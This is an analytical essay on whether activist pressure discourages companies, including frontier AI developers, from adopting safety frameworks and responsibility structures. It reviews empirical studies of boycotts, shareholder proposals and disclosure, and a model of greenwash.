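# Whether targeting responsive firms discourages companies from building safety structures

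## The worry about punishing responsible companies

Activists who object to a company's conduct can ask the government to change the law, or they can pressure the company directly with boycotts, protests, shareholder proposals and bad publicity. Some research finds that companies that present themselves as responsible attract more of this direct pressure than other companies. If the same is true in artificial intelligence, campaigns for safer AI may mainly target companies that have acted on safety, and other companies may learn to do less to avoid the pressure.

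Suppose there are two frontier AI developers, companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. One publishes a list of the dangers it will test for and promises to hold back any model that fails. A year later it releases a model before finishing one of the tests. An advocacy group compares the release with the document, finds the mismatch and starts a campaign. The other developer runs no such tests and has published nothing, so nobody can catch it breaking a promise or tries to. A manager at a third developer who sees this could reasonably decide to promise as little as possible.

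Both developers have real counterparts. Nolan and Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI in September 2026 of leaving out risk ratings that the company had promised in its published framework. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied with the law. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine developers, lists Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai as having no published safety framework.

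California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025), usually called SB 53, requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. New York and Illinois have enacted laws on the same subjects, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares them with California's. But companies still largely choose what goes into the framework. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, explain that the state trusts developers to design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while public bodies check the companies' claims. Each extra promise therefore gives regulators and campaigners one more thing to hold against the company. The third manager cannot stay silent in California, but can still keep the published framework vague.

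The general worry predates all of these frameworks. Sharon Gilad, a scholar of regulation, described it in *Why Would the Social Behavior of Good Firms Improve...* (2013), a short review in the journal *Jotwell* of the boycott study that King and McDonnell later published as *Good Firms, Good Targets* (2015). In Gilad's account of the study, responsible firms attract pressure and respond by investing still more in responsibility, while irresponsible firms escape notice and are "under little pressure to improve their poor social performance". Gilad contrasted this with the hope that activists would target irresponsible firms and reward responsible ones by leaving them alone.

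In Gilad's version, the responsible firms improve, and the harm is that the others are neglected. The worry about AI campaigns is a stronger claim, that responsible firms will get worse, or never become responsible at all, because they expect to be pressured. Evidence that campaigns push responsible firms to do more would support Gilad's version and count against the stronger claim.

Gilad was not surprised that well-regarded firms attract boycotts, since a good reputation mostly reflects commercial success and activists look for visible targets. She was troubled that firms announcing good deeds also attracted more boycotts. But she noted that this would be less troubling if announcements are a poor guide to how firms behave and activists see through them, because the campaigns would then be aimed at the right firms.

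### Private politics and the structures companies build

The economist David Baron introduced the term "private politics" for this kind of pressure. In *Private Politics* (2003), he used it for conflicts that people pursue and settle without relying on lawmakers or courts. These conflicts are still politics because people are trying to further their interests by imposing their will on others. Here the term covers activists' attempts to change a company's conduct by pressuring the company directly.

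Activists usually target companies through campaigns, which are public efforts to make a named company meet a demand. Baron and Diermeier (2007) break a campaign into a demand, a reward promised if the company complies and a harm threatened if it refuses. The reward is often little more than being left alone, and activists have trouble promising even that. In Baron's *Self-Regulation and the Market for Activism* (2016), a formal model of activists and the firms they might target, activists cannot commit to not campaigning. A company that improves has no guarantee that the improvement will satisfy anyone. If managers hold back from improving because they expect activists to follow each improvement with a larger demand, the company has a hold-up problem.

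According to Baron's short history of these tactics, activists in the 1970s concentrated on government and helped bring about a wave of social regulation. When that wave receded, many turned to companies directly. Some companies took too many resources to target or were too hard to hurt, so activists went after the businesses that supplied them or sold their goods. Such businesses are secondary targets, which are customers, investors or suppliers that activists press in order to influence another company. As the threat spread, more companies took up self-regulation, which means improving their conduct before a law or campaign forces them to.

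Some of that effort goes into responsibility structures, which are standing arrangements for handling social issues. In *A Dynamic Process Model of Private Politics*, McDonnell, King and Soule (2015) studied two of them in 300 large American firms between 1993 and 2009: a board committee responsible for social issues, and a regular public report on the firm's social conduct. Nike, their main example, denied responsibility for years for conditions in the factories that made its shoes. After protests at more than 40 universities with Nike contracts, it adopted a code of conduct for the factories in 1999. In 2001 it set up a board committee with four independent directors and began issuing an annual report.

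No firm in the sample gave up a committee or a report once it had one. King told Kellogg Insight, in *How Do Activists Create Change?* (2015), that a report often runs to 200 or 300 pages and that companies hire specialists to write it, in many cases former activists. McDonnell and colleagues argue that outsiders can learn a company's priorities from its report, which makes it easier for them to point to conduct that falls short. A structure could plausibly hurt the company that built it in this way.

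A safety structure is an AI developer's published safety framework, safety team, oversight body, outside testing or system for reporting incidents. Adopters are companies that have built such structures, and laggards are those that have built none or whose structures are far weaker than their rivals'.

The safety framework is the structure most likely to get a company into trouble. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a key part of these frameworks is the if-then commitment, in which a developer promises to take a specified action if a model reaches a capability level fixed in advance. A social responsibility report mostly describes what a company has already done, whereas an if-then commitment binds it to future conduct under competitive pressure, so an AI developer may be easier to catch failing to do what it said than the firms in the older research. However, *Evaluating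 AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria and found many commitments too vague for an outsider to tell whether the company had kept them. The vagueness could be self-protection, but it could equally come from the field being new, which Stelling and colleagues give as a reason for the low scores.

### Structure, announcement, reputation and receptivity

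Discussions of the worry often run together four things that a company can have separately.

A company has a structure if the committee, team or framework exists. McDonnell and King (2013), in *Keeping up Appearances*, call announcements of good deeds prosocial claims, meaning expressions of a company's commitment to socially accepted norms and activities. A developer can issue a press release about its concern for humanity without employing any safety researchers. Reputation is what other people think of the company, and it may rest on profits or products more than on conduct. A receptive firm has a record of granting activists' requests or negotiating over them, and it need not have adopted a structure.

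McDonnell and colleagues measure companies' receptivity by how they respond to proposals on social issues that shareholders submit for a vote at the annual meeting. A company can agree to a proposal, in which case the shareholder withdraws it, let it go to a vote, or ask the US Securities and Exchange Commission for permission to keep it off the ballot. Let *P* be the number of proposals the company grants in a year, *N* the number it fights and *V* the total. The score is *P*(*P* − *N*)/*V*² when the company grants more than it fights, *N*(*P* − *N*)/*V*² when it fights more than it grants, and zero when the two are equal. It ranges from −1 for a company that fights every proposal to 1 for one that grants them all. A company that receives four proposals, grants three and fights one scores 3 × 2/16, or about 0.38.

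In their data, each structure is loosely related to three other traits. The table gives the correlations, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no linear relation. The admiration scores come from *Fortune* magazine's survey of managers in the same industry, and the responsibility ratings come from a commercial rating firm.

| | Admired by peers | Rated as responsible | Receptive to activists |
|---|---|---|---|
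| Has a board committee | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Issues a public report | 0.04 | 0.12 | −0.03 |

The traits in the columns are also barely correlated with one another. The largest correlation is 0.10, between admiration and receptivity. Some of this weakness comes from the measures, since about seven in ten yearly observations have a receptivity score of exactly zero and the researchers had to estimate more than a quarter of the responsibility ratings. A low correlation across all firms can also hide a change within particular firms, and McDonnell and colleagues find that companies became more receptive after adopting a structure, compared with similar companies that did not. Still, a company's reputation in these data does not reliably predict whether it had a committee.

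The boycott study that prompted Gilad's review measured companies' announcements and reputations, not their safety structures. A finding that boycotts target admired companies or companies that make many announcements does not show that a company would attract more boycotts by setting up a safety team and saying little about it.

It is easy to make a similar mistake about receptivity. *Taking Aim* (McDonnell, Soule and King, 2017) describes two schools of thought about which companies activists target. One expects them to choose receptive companies, which give in easily. The other expects them to choose the most resistant companies, whose stubbornness provokes outrage and attracts supporters. Either could be right even if no company is targeted because of its structures. If campaigners return to a developer because it answered their last letter, its responsiveness is what attracts them, and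 closing its safety team would not help.

### Four claims that the worry needs

The worry that campaigns discourage safety structures is a chain of four claims:

1. Adopters face more campaigns because they adopted.
2. Those campaigns cost a company more than the structure saves it.
3. Managers foresee this.
4. Managers therefore avoid, weaken or hide safety structures.

The claim about targeting is causal. The adoption penalty is the extra loss a company suffers from campaigns because it adopted a structure, so measuring it would require comparing the company with itself in the same year without the structure, which nobody can observe. Adopters differ from other firms in ways that would attract activists anyway. In the data of McDonnell and colleagues, for example, firms with a board committee tended to have more employees. Causation may also run the other way, if companies build structures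 after activists have attacked them. Either pattern would make adopters look punished for adopting when they were not.

There is some evidence that activists go easier on companies that improve. In *Extending Nonmarket Strategy*, Baron, Neale and Rao (2016) ran an online experiment with a self-regulating firm and a profit-maximising one. The confrontational activist threatened the self-regulating firm with a less aggressive campaign than the other firm. This shows that responsible companies are not inevitably penalised, but an online game is very different from the work of an advocacy group with donors and a press office. The result also concerns how aggressive campaigns are more than how often companies are targeted.

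Even if adopters face more campaigns, the harm may be small, and the structure may bring benefits that outweigh it. A safety team can prevent an expensive accident, and McDonnell and colleagues suggest that a board committee can spot a grievance before it grows into a public fight. A developer could face two extra campaigns a year and still be better off. In that case, the second claim would be false even though adopters are penalized.

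The worry depends on companies foreseeing that they might be targeted, which is the part of the argument researchers have examined least. Baron's 2016 model assumes that companies decide how to behave before they know whether activists will target them, and that they take the threat into account. Amer and Bonardi (2023) observe that research on private politics has concentrated on how companies react after activists attack. The foresight need not be sophisticated, since a manager can learn from seeing a rival targeted. But a developer that sets up a safety team to attract staff, or writes a framework because the law requires one, may never consider the campaigns.

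Theory does not establish how managers who foresee a loss will respond. In Baron's model, a stronger threat from activists leads more companies to improve in advance, and fewer campaigns take place. The worry is justified only if companies respond in the opposite way. A developer might never write a framework, or it might keep one but remove the thresholds that an outsider could check. It might also keep running its tests but stop publishing the results, which would leave the public about as safe as before but unable to confirm it. Counting published frameworks would detect only the first of these responses.

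The worry fails if any one of the four claims is false, so it is less likely to be right than it sounds. Someone who thinks each claim is 70 percent likely, given the ones before it, should put the chance that all four are true at about 24 percent.

Gilad's original complaint is easier to defend because it requires only that campaigns pass over the companies with the worst conduct. Campaigners who reject the idea that pressure discourages companies from adopting safety structures would still have to answer it. If campaigns do deter adoption, there is a case for easing pressure on the companies that adopt, but if they only miss the worst companies, the remedy is to find a way to reach those companies.

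## Checking who is targeted and who adopts responsibility structures

The worry starts from the claim that adopters face more campaigns because they adopted. McDonnell and colleagues' study of 300 large American firms is useful for testing this because it records when each firm set up a board committee or began a public report, and how many boycotts and shareholder proposals it faced each year. Adopters did face more of both, but pressure tended to come before the structure, and firms that fought activists faced more pressure than firms that cooperated.

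The researchers picked firms at random from companies that were in the Fortune 500 at some point between 1993 and 2009. They searched news databases for boycotts and found 210. They took shareholder proposals from the archive of a coalition of religious groups and other investors that has coordinated such proposals since 1971. They counted each boycott and each proposal on a social issue as one challenge. The average firm received a proposal about every two years and faced a boycott about every sixteen.

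### Pressure tends to come before the structure

McDonnell and colleagues first estimated, for each year, the odds that a firm without a responsibility structure would adopt one, given the number of challenges it had faced the year before. They controlled for the firm's size, press coverage, standing among its peers, financial performance, responsibility rating and industry, and for the calendar year.

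With each additional challenge, the odds that a firm would publish its first report were about 16 percent higher, and the odds that it would set up a committee were about 26 percent higher. Both effects are modest. The odds of a first report also rose by more than a quarter each year, presumably because reporting was becoming normal. The result for reports is less certain than the one for committees because the estimate is 1.9 times its standard error. That just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, unless one assumes in advance that challenges can only encourage adoption.

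Boycotts and proposals seemed to lead to different structures. Each boycott raised the odds of a new committee by about 65 percent but did not predict reports, while each proposal raised the odds of a first report by about 21 percent. McDonnell and colleagues suggest that a boycott threatens a firm's reputation, so the firm wants directors who can hear complaints early, whereas proposals worry investors, so the firm gives them more information. But when the researchers estimated both kinds of adoption together, proposals predicted committees too.

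The structures were mostly not direct concessions to activists. Shareholders submitted 194 proposals for a report or a fuller one, but a company published its first report the following year in only three cases. Nobody submitted a proposal for a committee. McDonnell and colleagues therefore see the structures as a defence against pressure in general.

Neither a firm's responsibility rating nor its record of cooperating with activists predicted whether it would adopt a responsibility structure. Adopters were more likely than other firms to have been under attack already. These findings do not fit the idea that conscientious companies set up committees and are then attacked for it.

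Across all firms and years, the number of challenges a firm faces has a correlation of 0.25 with having a committee and 0.24 with issuing a report. Some of this apparent penalty for adopting comes from size, since big firms attract more challenges and are also more likely to have committees. Adjusting for employee numbers and press coverage, using the other correlations in the paper, lowers the two figures to about 0.17 and 0.16.

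The remaining association between adoption and later challenges still includes the effect of the pressure that led firms to adopt. A firm that faced a boycott in 1996 and set up a committee in 1997 counts as an adopter in every later year of the data. If activists tend to return to companies they have fought before, that firm will keep facing more challenges than most, even if the committee has no effect.

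Some companies may also adopt responsibility structures because they saw activists target a rival. McDonnell and colleagues accept that this may happen as structures become common. Their model would mostly not capture this, because it includes only challenges to the firm itself, and adoption prompted by a rival's troubles would appear as part of the general upward trend. Amer and Bonardi point out that activists would affect an industry more if companies improved before being attacked rather than only afterward. The 16 and 26 percent figures could therefore understate how much pressure encourages adoption.

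They could also overstate how much it achieves. *Heterogeneous Stakeholder Pressure* (2026) uses 785 yearly observations of American firms and separates substantive responsibility practices from symbolic ones and from mere compliance. It reports that firms' later adoption of substantive practices was 7.5 percentage points lower when shareholder proposals covered a wider mix of issues, and 7.7 points lower when the proposals came from a wider mix of groups. McDonnell and colleagues counted challenges without measuring how varied they were, and a board committee can be symbolic. It is quite possible that more pressure leads firms to create more committees, but that they adopt fewer substantive practices when the pressure is spread across many issues or groups.

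### What changed at the companies that adopted

McDonnell and colleagues then asked whether companies treated activists differently after adopting. They paired each adopter with a firm that seemed about equally likely to adopt that year but did not. This gave 121 pairs, 77 for reports and 44 for committees. They compared each firm's receptivity score in the year before the adoption with its score in the year after.

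Adopters' receptivity scores rose by 0.232 relative to those of their matches. A firm that receives one proposal a year scores 1 if it grants the proposal, 0 if it lets shareholders vote and −1 if it tries to keep the proposal off the ballot. For such a firm, a gap of 0.232 is about what results from granting one in every four proposals instead of letting shareholders vote on it.

The researchers repeated the comparison over longer periods. They report the change at the matched firms and the difference between that change and the one at the adopters. Adding the two gives the change at the adopters.

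| Years after adoption | Change at adopters | Change at matched firms | Gap | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.085 | −0.147 | 0.232 | 121 |
| 2 | +0.041 | −0.113 | 0.154 | 100 |
| 3 | +0.120 | −0.108 | 0.228 | 85 |
| 4 | +0.076 | −0.136 | 0.212 | 73 |

The gap was still there four years later, although by then the estimate was only about twice its standard error. The adopters did not change very much. In the first comparison, more than 60 percent of the gap comes from the matched firms becoming more hostile. If the adopters would otherwise have become more hostile too, as the matching assumes, the whole gap is still an effect of adopting. But it would then be more accurate to say that structures kept companies receptive while similar companies became more hostile.

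Another problem is that the score counts a withdrawn proposal as a sign of receptivity. ProMarket's *NGOs Seek Exposure First to Influence Corporate Boardrooms* (2026) describes research in which advocacy groups' campaigns about six months before a company's annual meeting led shareholders to settle with management and withdraw their proposals more often. A company may therefore look receptive because it is under pressure at the time. McDonnell and colleagues controlled for the number of boycotts and proposals each firm faced, but not for other kinds of campaign.

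They also checked whether the adopters were simply becoming more responsible, which could explain both the structures and the friendlier treatment of activists. The adopters' responsibility ratings did not improve relative to those of their matches. This supports the argument that the structures themselves made companies more receptive. It also means the study has no evidence that the structures improved anything except the handling of proposals, and the researchers leave that question to future work.

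No company gave up its structures in seventeen years, which is weak evidence that they did not regularly bring damaging campaigns. The evidence is weak because abolishing a committee on social responsibility would invite bad publicity. A company could instead keep the committee and ignore its advice, and the data record only whether the committee existed.

The comparison measures how companies responded to activists and only controls for campaigns, so it does not show whether activists targeted adopters more after they adopted. For adoption to carry a penalty, greater receptivity would also have to attract more campaigns. McDonnell and colleagues raise this possibility in a footnote but do not test it. Some observers had noticed companies excluding more shareholder proposals from their ballots, and McDonnell and colleagues speculate that companies that had opened up might be restricting access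 again because their openness had brought a surge of proposals.

### Resistant, neutral and receptive companies

The same data give some idea of whether cooperating with activists attracts more of them. McDonnell and colleagues sorted the yearly observations by receptivity score, calling a firm resistant if its score was below zero, neutral at zero and receptive above zero.

| | Yearly observations | Boycotts per year | Social proposals per year |
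|---|---|---|---|
| Resistant | 304 | 0.22 | 1.46 |
| Neutral | 3,654 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| Receptive | 1,130 | 0.08 | 0.63 |

Receptive firms faced more than twice as many challenges as neutral firms, but fewer than half as many as resistant firms, which refused to deal with activists.

These are raw averages, and the groups differ in other ways. The typical resistant firm had about a third more employees than the typical receptive firm and about three times as many as the typical neutral one. It also got more press coverage. The three groups had similar responsibility ratings, so the extra challenges to resistant firms do not seem to reflect worse conduct, at least by the rating firm's measure.

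Being challenged may also cause a company to resist. A company can only fight proposals it receives, and one that receives a dozen a year has more reason to involve its lawyers than one that receives a single polite request.

The neutral group is harder to interpret because of how the researchers handled years without proposals. If a firm received none in a given year, they carried forward its most recent score. Firms that had never received a proposal had no score to carry forward, but nearly every firm and year in the study appears in one of the three groups, so the researchers presumably scored these firms as zero. The neutral group would then combine companies that let shareholders vote on everything with companies that activists had never approached. Including the companies that were never approached would lower the group's averages even if a neutral attitude offered no protection.

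McDonnell and colleagues tried two other codings, setting every year without proposals to zero in one and leaving those years out in the other. Their findings about adoption and receptivity held up under both. But the averages in the table are only descriptive, and the low figures for neutral firms may partly result from the method.

*Taking Aim*, a 2017 paper, sets out the disagreement over whether activists prefer easy targets or stubborn ones. McDonnell and colleagues argue that both sides are partly right, with the most receptive and most resistant companies the most likely targets and neutral companies the least likely. They tested the idea on 300 large firms over fifteen years. The averages above fit this pattern, but resistant companies face much more pressure than receptive ones. Pressure on neutral companies may be lower partly because activists had never noticed some of them.

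If the argument is right, the effect of adopting a responsibility structure would depend on how receptive the company was before. A company that used to fight every proposal might become more neutral after setting up a committee and face fewer campaigns, while a neutral company might become receptive and face more. Most observations were neutral, so the second case is probably more common. This is a plausible way that targeting responsive firms could discourage companies from building these structures.

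The mechanism would not add much pressure, though. If a neutral company became receptive and began to attract challenges at the receptive group's average rate, it would receive one additional proposal about every three years and one additional boycott about every twenty. These estimates are probably too high, because receptive firms were also larger. A particularly prominent company could face many more challenges than the average.

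### Visibility and responsibility as causes of targeting

Activists might target a company because it is well known or because it claims to be responsible. These reasons are easy to confuse because famous companies tend to have more elaborate responsibility programmes. If only visibility matters, a famous company without responsibility structures attracts as many campaigns as an equally famous company with them, and an obscure company with them attracts few. Targeting would give managers a reason to avoid these structures only if companies that have them attracted more campaigns than equally visible companies that don't.

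Adopting a safety framework can also make a company more visible, because the framework may get press coverage that attracts campaigners who had never thought about the company. In that case adopting does bring more campaigns, but comparing only companies with the same amount of coverage will hide this effect. Studies that control for visibility can therefore understate the penalty for adopting, while studies that ignore visibility will overstate it.

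King and McDonnell's boycott study is the main source for the view that responsibility attracts campaigns. Using American data they collected for 1990 to 2005, King and McDonnell tested whether a good reputation protects a company, because activists feel goodwill towards it and the public forgives the occasional lapse, or is a liability, because people expect more of the company and notice when it falls short. According to Gilad's review in Jotwell, they measured responsibility by counting a company's announcements of good deeds in the six months before a boycott.

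King and McDonnell conclude that good reputations and announcements are both liabilities, because bad behaviour stands out more at a company known for being good and because activists want the publicity that comes with a well-known target. The second reason would apply to any famous company, so only the first would mean that companies are penalised for presenting themselves as responsible.

The order of announcements and boycotts does not show which caused the other, because companies under criticism often respond with good deeds. Georgetown University's *Boycotts Convince Highly Reputable Companies to Increase Giving* describes McDonnell's research with King on 221 companies boycotted over the same fifteen years. Highly reputable companies generally responded by increasing their charitable giving, by up to 30 percent. A company that faces one boycott, announces donations and then faces another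 will appear in the data as one whose announcements preceded a boycott. Even a first boycott usually follows weeks or months of complaints, during which the company may already be trying to improve its image.

Evidence from the clothing industry suggests that visibility matters more in determining which firms activists target. Ohio State University's *Study finds why some firms are named and shamed by activists* describes a study by the sociologists Tim Bartley and Curtis Child of 151 large American clothing, textile and footwear firms between 1993 and 2000, when activists were campaigning against sweatshops. According to Bartley, activists could credibly have accused nearly all the large clothing firms of benefiting from sweatshops, but named only a small share. Activists targeted about a quarter of the 151 firms at some point.

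This setting is useful because misconduct was too widespread to explain much of the pattern of targeting. Bartley and Child compared the firms on size, place in the supply chain, advertising and business reputation. They also checked two links to social responsibility, which were having a charitable foundation and appearing on a stock index of companies that a rating firm judged responsible. Larger firms were more likely to become targets. Heavy investment in branding and a good business reputation each more than doubled the odds. Neither the foundation nor the index listing had a clear effect once the researchers allowed for the other factors.

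Liz Claiborne and Tultex, a lesser-known company, both bought clothes from Mexican factories with similar wages, hours and recruitment of young women. Activists scrutinised Liz Claiborne's suppliers in Central America but left Tultex alone. Tultex did little to make its own brands mean anything to customers, and people in the business did not think highly of the company.

Responsibility did seem to matter in combination with other traits. Bartley and Child also looked for sets of traits that nearly always accompanied heavy targeting. Firms that were large, strongly branded, well regarded, on the responsibility index and had a foundation were almost certain to become major targets, scoring 0.93 on a scale where 1 means that every such firm was a major target. This fits the idea that a famous company makes a better story when it claims to be virtuous, but it does not show how much the responsibility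 links added, since being large, branded and well regarded already made a firm an attractive target. The researchers also found a few large firms with links to philanthropy or responsibility that activists mostly left alone, and they suggest that such links may sometimes give some protection to companies with few other weak points.

Once activists had targeted a firm, they were more likely to target it again. This supports the earlier suspicion that adopters in the 2015 study may have kept attracting challenges because activists were already targeting them. Bartley and Child expected a similar study of the 2000s to find a correlation between responsibility programmes and campaigns, mostly because campaigns had caused the programmes.

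Everyday criticism follows much the same pattern as large campaigns. Breitinger and Bonardi (2016), in *Private Politics Daily*, examined 8,054 criticisms of 451 very large companies in the media and online between 2006 and 2009, leaving out boycotts and other organised actions. They estimated that owning a top brand raised a company's chance of attracting any criticism in a given year by 17 percentage points, and that larger sales also raised it substantially. Belonging to the Dow Jones Sustainability Index, a list of companies that score well on social and environmental measures, raised it by 5 points.

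The 5-point effect is uncertain, since the estimate is only 1.6 times its standard error. Index membership had no significant effect on whether a company attracted severe criticism, and disclosing carbon emissions to an outside reporting project had no detectable effect on either outcome. The disclosure result bears more directly on responsibility structures, because regular disclosure is a company's own practice, while others award index listings.

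The disclosure result also shows that a raw association can mislead. Before adjustment, the correlation between disclosure and being criticised was 0.25, the same as the correlation between committees and challenges in the 2015 study. But companies that disclosed were also much bigger on average, and the association almost disappeared once Breitinger and Bonardi adjusted for sales, brands, industry and country. The association between committees and challenges might also shrink further with fuller adjustment, though board committees differ from carbon disclosures and the companies in the 2015 study were all very large.

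Factors other than fame also affect which companies activists target. Breitinger and Bonardi found that companies from less democratic and less politically stable countries were also more likely to attract criticism, which suggests that activists were looking for bad conduct more than publicity. Acharya, Gras and Krause (2021) studied shareholder proposals at 992 American public companies over eight years. They found that a company's record with the groups it depends on directly, such as customers and employees, and its record with the wider community each had a separate effect on whether activists targeted it. In their account, activists consider both how receptive a company is likely to be and how much it needs to comply. The pattern was stronger at companies with money to spare.

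Activists do seem to consider how companies behave, and visibility alone cannot explain which ones they target. But Acharya and colleagues measured companies' overall social performance, which covers far more than whether they have a committee or publish a report, so a company with a poor record would still have one after creating a committee.

The gap between structures and public claims is especially wide when activists object to the claims themselves. *The Value of NGO Activism* (2025) examines advocacy groups' allegations that companies made false or misleading statements about their environmental and social conduct, mainly in advertisements, product labels and packaging. It reports that even though these complaints were about hypocrisy, the accused were mainly large, visible companies in oil and gas or in industries that sell to consumers. A small company that exaggerates on its packaging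 is much less likely to be accused. Shareholder proposals on environmental and social matters also increased after the allegations, so pressure from advocacy groups may lead to pressure from shareholders.

Activist hedge funds, which buy shares in a company and press it to raise short-term profits, do seem to choose companies because they are responsible, but they want them to be less so. Rotterdam School of Management (2020) describes research finding that the funds were more likely to target companies with strong responsibility programmes, which they saw as a sign of wasted money. Earlier research had found that companies cut these programmes after the funds arrived. This penalises responsible companies, but campaigners who want more responsibility do not cause it and could not remove it by choosing different targets.

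### Whether adopting attracts campaigns

None of these studies compares how often activists targeted a company before and after it adopted a structure, and nobody else appears to have published such a comparison. McDonnell and colleagues collected the data for one. They recorded the year of each adoption and the challenges each firm faced every year, and they matched each adopter to another firm. Their analysis could be rerun with the number of challenges as the outcome instead of the receptivity score.

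Firms tend to adopt responsibility structures after unusually bad years, and the year after a bad year is usually better whatever the firm does. A simple before-and-after comparison would therefore make the structures look protective even if they did nothing. Matching each adopter with a firm that had just had an equally bad year would be essential, and would remove most of this bias.

Boycotts alone would be too rare to show whether adopting a responsibility structure changes how often a firm is targeted. At the average rate for the sample, the 121 adopters together would face seven or eight boycotts a year, and even a doubling would be hard to distinguish from chance. They would receive about 57 shareholder proposals a year, enough to detect a large change but not a small one. Proposals are also a mild form of pressure, so a study based on them could miss a change in the harsher campaigns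 that managers fear more.

Until someone makes that comparison, the claim that firms face more campaigns because they adopted responsibility structures is only partly supported. Adopters did face more challenges, at least among large American firms in the 1990s and 2000s, but much of the difference probably comes from their size and fame and from the pressure that led them to adopt. The boycott study gives some reason to think that a well-known company increases its risk of being targeted by announcing good deeds, although the announcements may partly be a response to trouble that had already started.

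There is no good evidence that having a committee or publishing a report makes a company more or less likely to be targeted. The closest test, which looked at carbon disclosure, found no effect. It is more likely than not that a famous company attracts campaigns by advertising its virtue, but less likely than not that it attracts them just by having a committee or publishing a report.

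## Checking whether criticism makes firms hide or abandon their efforts

Even if a famous company attracts campaigns by advertising its virtue, the campaigns discourage good conduct only if managers respond by pulling back. A company that activists criticise, or that sees them criticise a rival, can respond in four ways. It can do less, for example by closing a testing programme, or it can do more. It can say less, by running the same tests but keeping the results private. It can also keep a policy on paper that nobody follows.

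There is reasonable evidence that criticism makes some companies say less, and rather more evidence that pressure makes companies say or do more. There is little evidence that it makes them do less.

### Companies that keep quiet

In *Strategic Silence*, Carlos and Lewis (2017) studied companies that chose not to publicize an environmental certification they had earned. They focused on the Dow Jones Sustainability Index, a listing that most companies would presumably want credit for. They argue that companies kept quiet to avoid charges of hypocrisy, since critics can contrast an advertised listing with a company's worst conduct. The Alliance for Research on Corporate Sustainability, a partnership of academic institutions to which both researchers belong, called the effect "green hush" and attributed it to campaigns against sustainable businesses.

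Managers have described the same caution in interviews. Lyon and Maxwell (2011), in *Greenwash*, cite Peloza's 2005 interviews with managers in charge of corporate social responsibility. Many feared that promoting their good works would look self-serving, and they did little or no promotion. Lyon and Maxwell also compare BP with Exxon. At the 2002 Earth Summit in Johannesburg, activists gave BP a mock award for a rebranding campaign that highlighted its renewable energy and left out its oil exploration. Exxon, one of the loudest sceptics about climate change, attracted less attention.

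The silent companies in the certification study were still doing well enough to be on the index, so they had not abandoned their efforts. But a company that gave up and lost its place would have had no listing to hide, so the study cannot show how many companies did that.

Silence may also slow adoption at other companies. In a post for LSE Business Review, the two researchers argued that good practices spread largely because companies compare themselves with one another, so a silent company reduces the pressure on others to follow. Lewis observed that practices take off when a prominent company such as Walmart adopts them. If criticism makes leading companies keep quiet, it could slow adoption even among rivals who don't fear criticism, because they wouldn't hear that a leading company had adopted anything. This is a prediction based on how practices usually spread, and a fair test would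 have to track what rivals do.

### How punishing half-truths can produce silence

Lyon and Maxwell built a model in which criticism silences the better companies in particular. They define greenwash as publicising the good news about a company's record while withholding the bad. In the model, a company has two activities. Each turns out well with probability *r*, adding *u* to the company's value, and otherwise adds a smaller amount *d*. The manager learns how each activity turned out with probability *θ*, and then discloses whatever will most raise the share price. The manager can withhold facts but not lie. Investors know *r* and *θ*, and draw conclusions from what the manager leaves out.

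An activist investigates any company that reports one success and says nothing about its other activity. If the manager is hiding a failure, with probability *α* the activist finds out and runs a campaign that costs the company *P*, so the expected penalty is *αP*. The activist does not punish a company for a bad record or for complete silence.

The penalty matters only to a manager who knows of one success and one failure. Suppose a success is worth 100 and a failure is worth nothing. Reporting both makes the company worth 100. Reporting only the success makes it worth 100 plus whatever investors think the unmentioned activity is worth, minus the expected penalty. Reporting nothing makes it worth whatever investors think two unmentioned activities are worth.

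If investors expect managers to hide failures, they will assume that an activity goes unmentioned for one of two reasons. Either the manager does not know how it turned out, which has probability 1 − *θ*, or it failed and the manager knows, which has probability (1 − *r*)*θ*. These add up to 1 − *rθ*. Only an activity with an unknown outcome has any value on average, and that value is 100*r*. So an unmentioned activity is worth

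100 × *r*(1 − *θ*) / (1 − *rθ*).

In this example, a green company's activities succeed 90 percent of the time, a dirty company's activities succeed 30 percent of the time, and both managers learn each outcome half the time. An unmentioned activity is worth about 82 at the green company and 18 at the dirty one. The table shows what each company would be worth.

| | Reports both | Reports only the success | Reports nothing |
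|---|---|---|---|
| Green company, no penalty | 100 | 182 | 164 |
| Dirty company, no penalty | 100 | 118 | 35 |
| Green company, expected penalty of 50 | 100 | 140 | 155 |
| Dirty company, expected penalty of 50 | 100 | 80 | 35 |

Without a penalty, both companies report only the success. With a penalty of 50, the dirty company reports both outcomes and the green company reports nothing. In the last two rows, investors have adjusted their expectations. Once companies stop reporting a success while hiding a failure, investors take a lone success at face value, and they know that the green company may have had both a success and a failure when it reports nothing.

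The companies respond differently because investors already think well of the green company, so it gains little by announcing a success and loses a lot by admitting a failure. They already expect the dirty company to fail, so admitting a failure does it little harm, and it badly needs credit for a success.

Once the penalty is large enough to end greenwash, companies with *r* above 1/(2 − *θ*) report nothing and those below it report everything. The dividing line is 0.67 in the example and rises as managers become better informed. If managers learned each outcome 90 percent of the time, the line would be 0.91. A large enough penalty would then make even the green company report both outcomes, because investors would no longer believe that its manager didn't know them.

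Lyon and Maxwell conclude that activists who want more disclosure need to be careful about which companies they accuse of greenwash. But their result depends on silence going unpunished. A green company would have less reason to say nothing if activists or regulators penalised silence too. California's law already prevents large AI developers from staying completely silent.

The model also has only one kind of critic, while real companies answer to several. Lyon's later research, described in the University of Michigan's *Brownwashing*, examined companies that understate their environmental progress as well as those that exaggerate it. Growing companies and those seeking regulators' approval for new projects were more likely to exaggerate. Lyon's explanation was that "companies communicate based on who's watching them most closely". A company that keeps quiet about a climate goal may therefore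 be hiding it from investors who would consider it a waste of money, such as the activist hedge funds that target responsible firms. If so, less pressure from environmental campaigners would not make the company more open.

### Doing less

In Lyon and Maxwell's main analysis, the manager decides what to say about activities that have already taken place, so the analysis cannot show companies abandoning them. But companies in the model do have a reason not to install an environmental management system, a set of procedures for tracking a company's effects on the environment. Installing one makes the manager more likely to know about failures, so investors become more suspicious when the company says nothing. A manager with a failure to hide would rather not have the system, and no company in the model gains by installing one.

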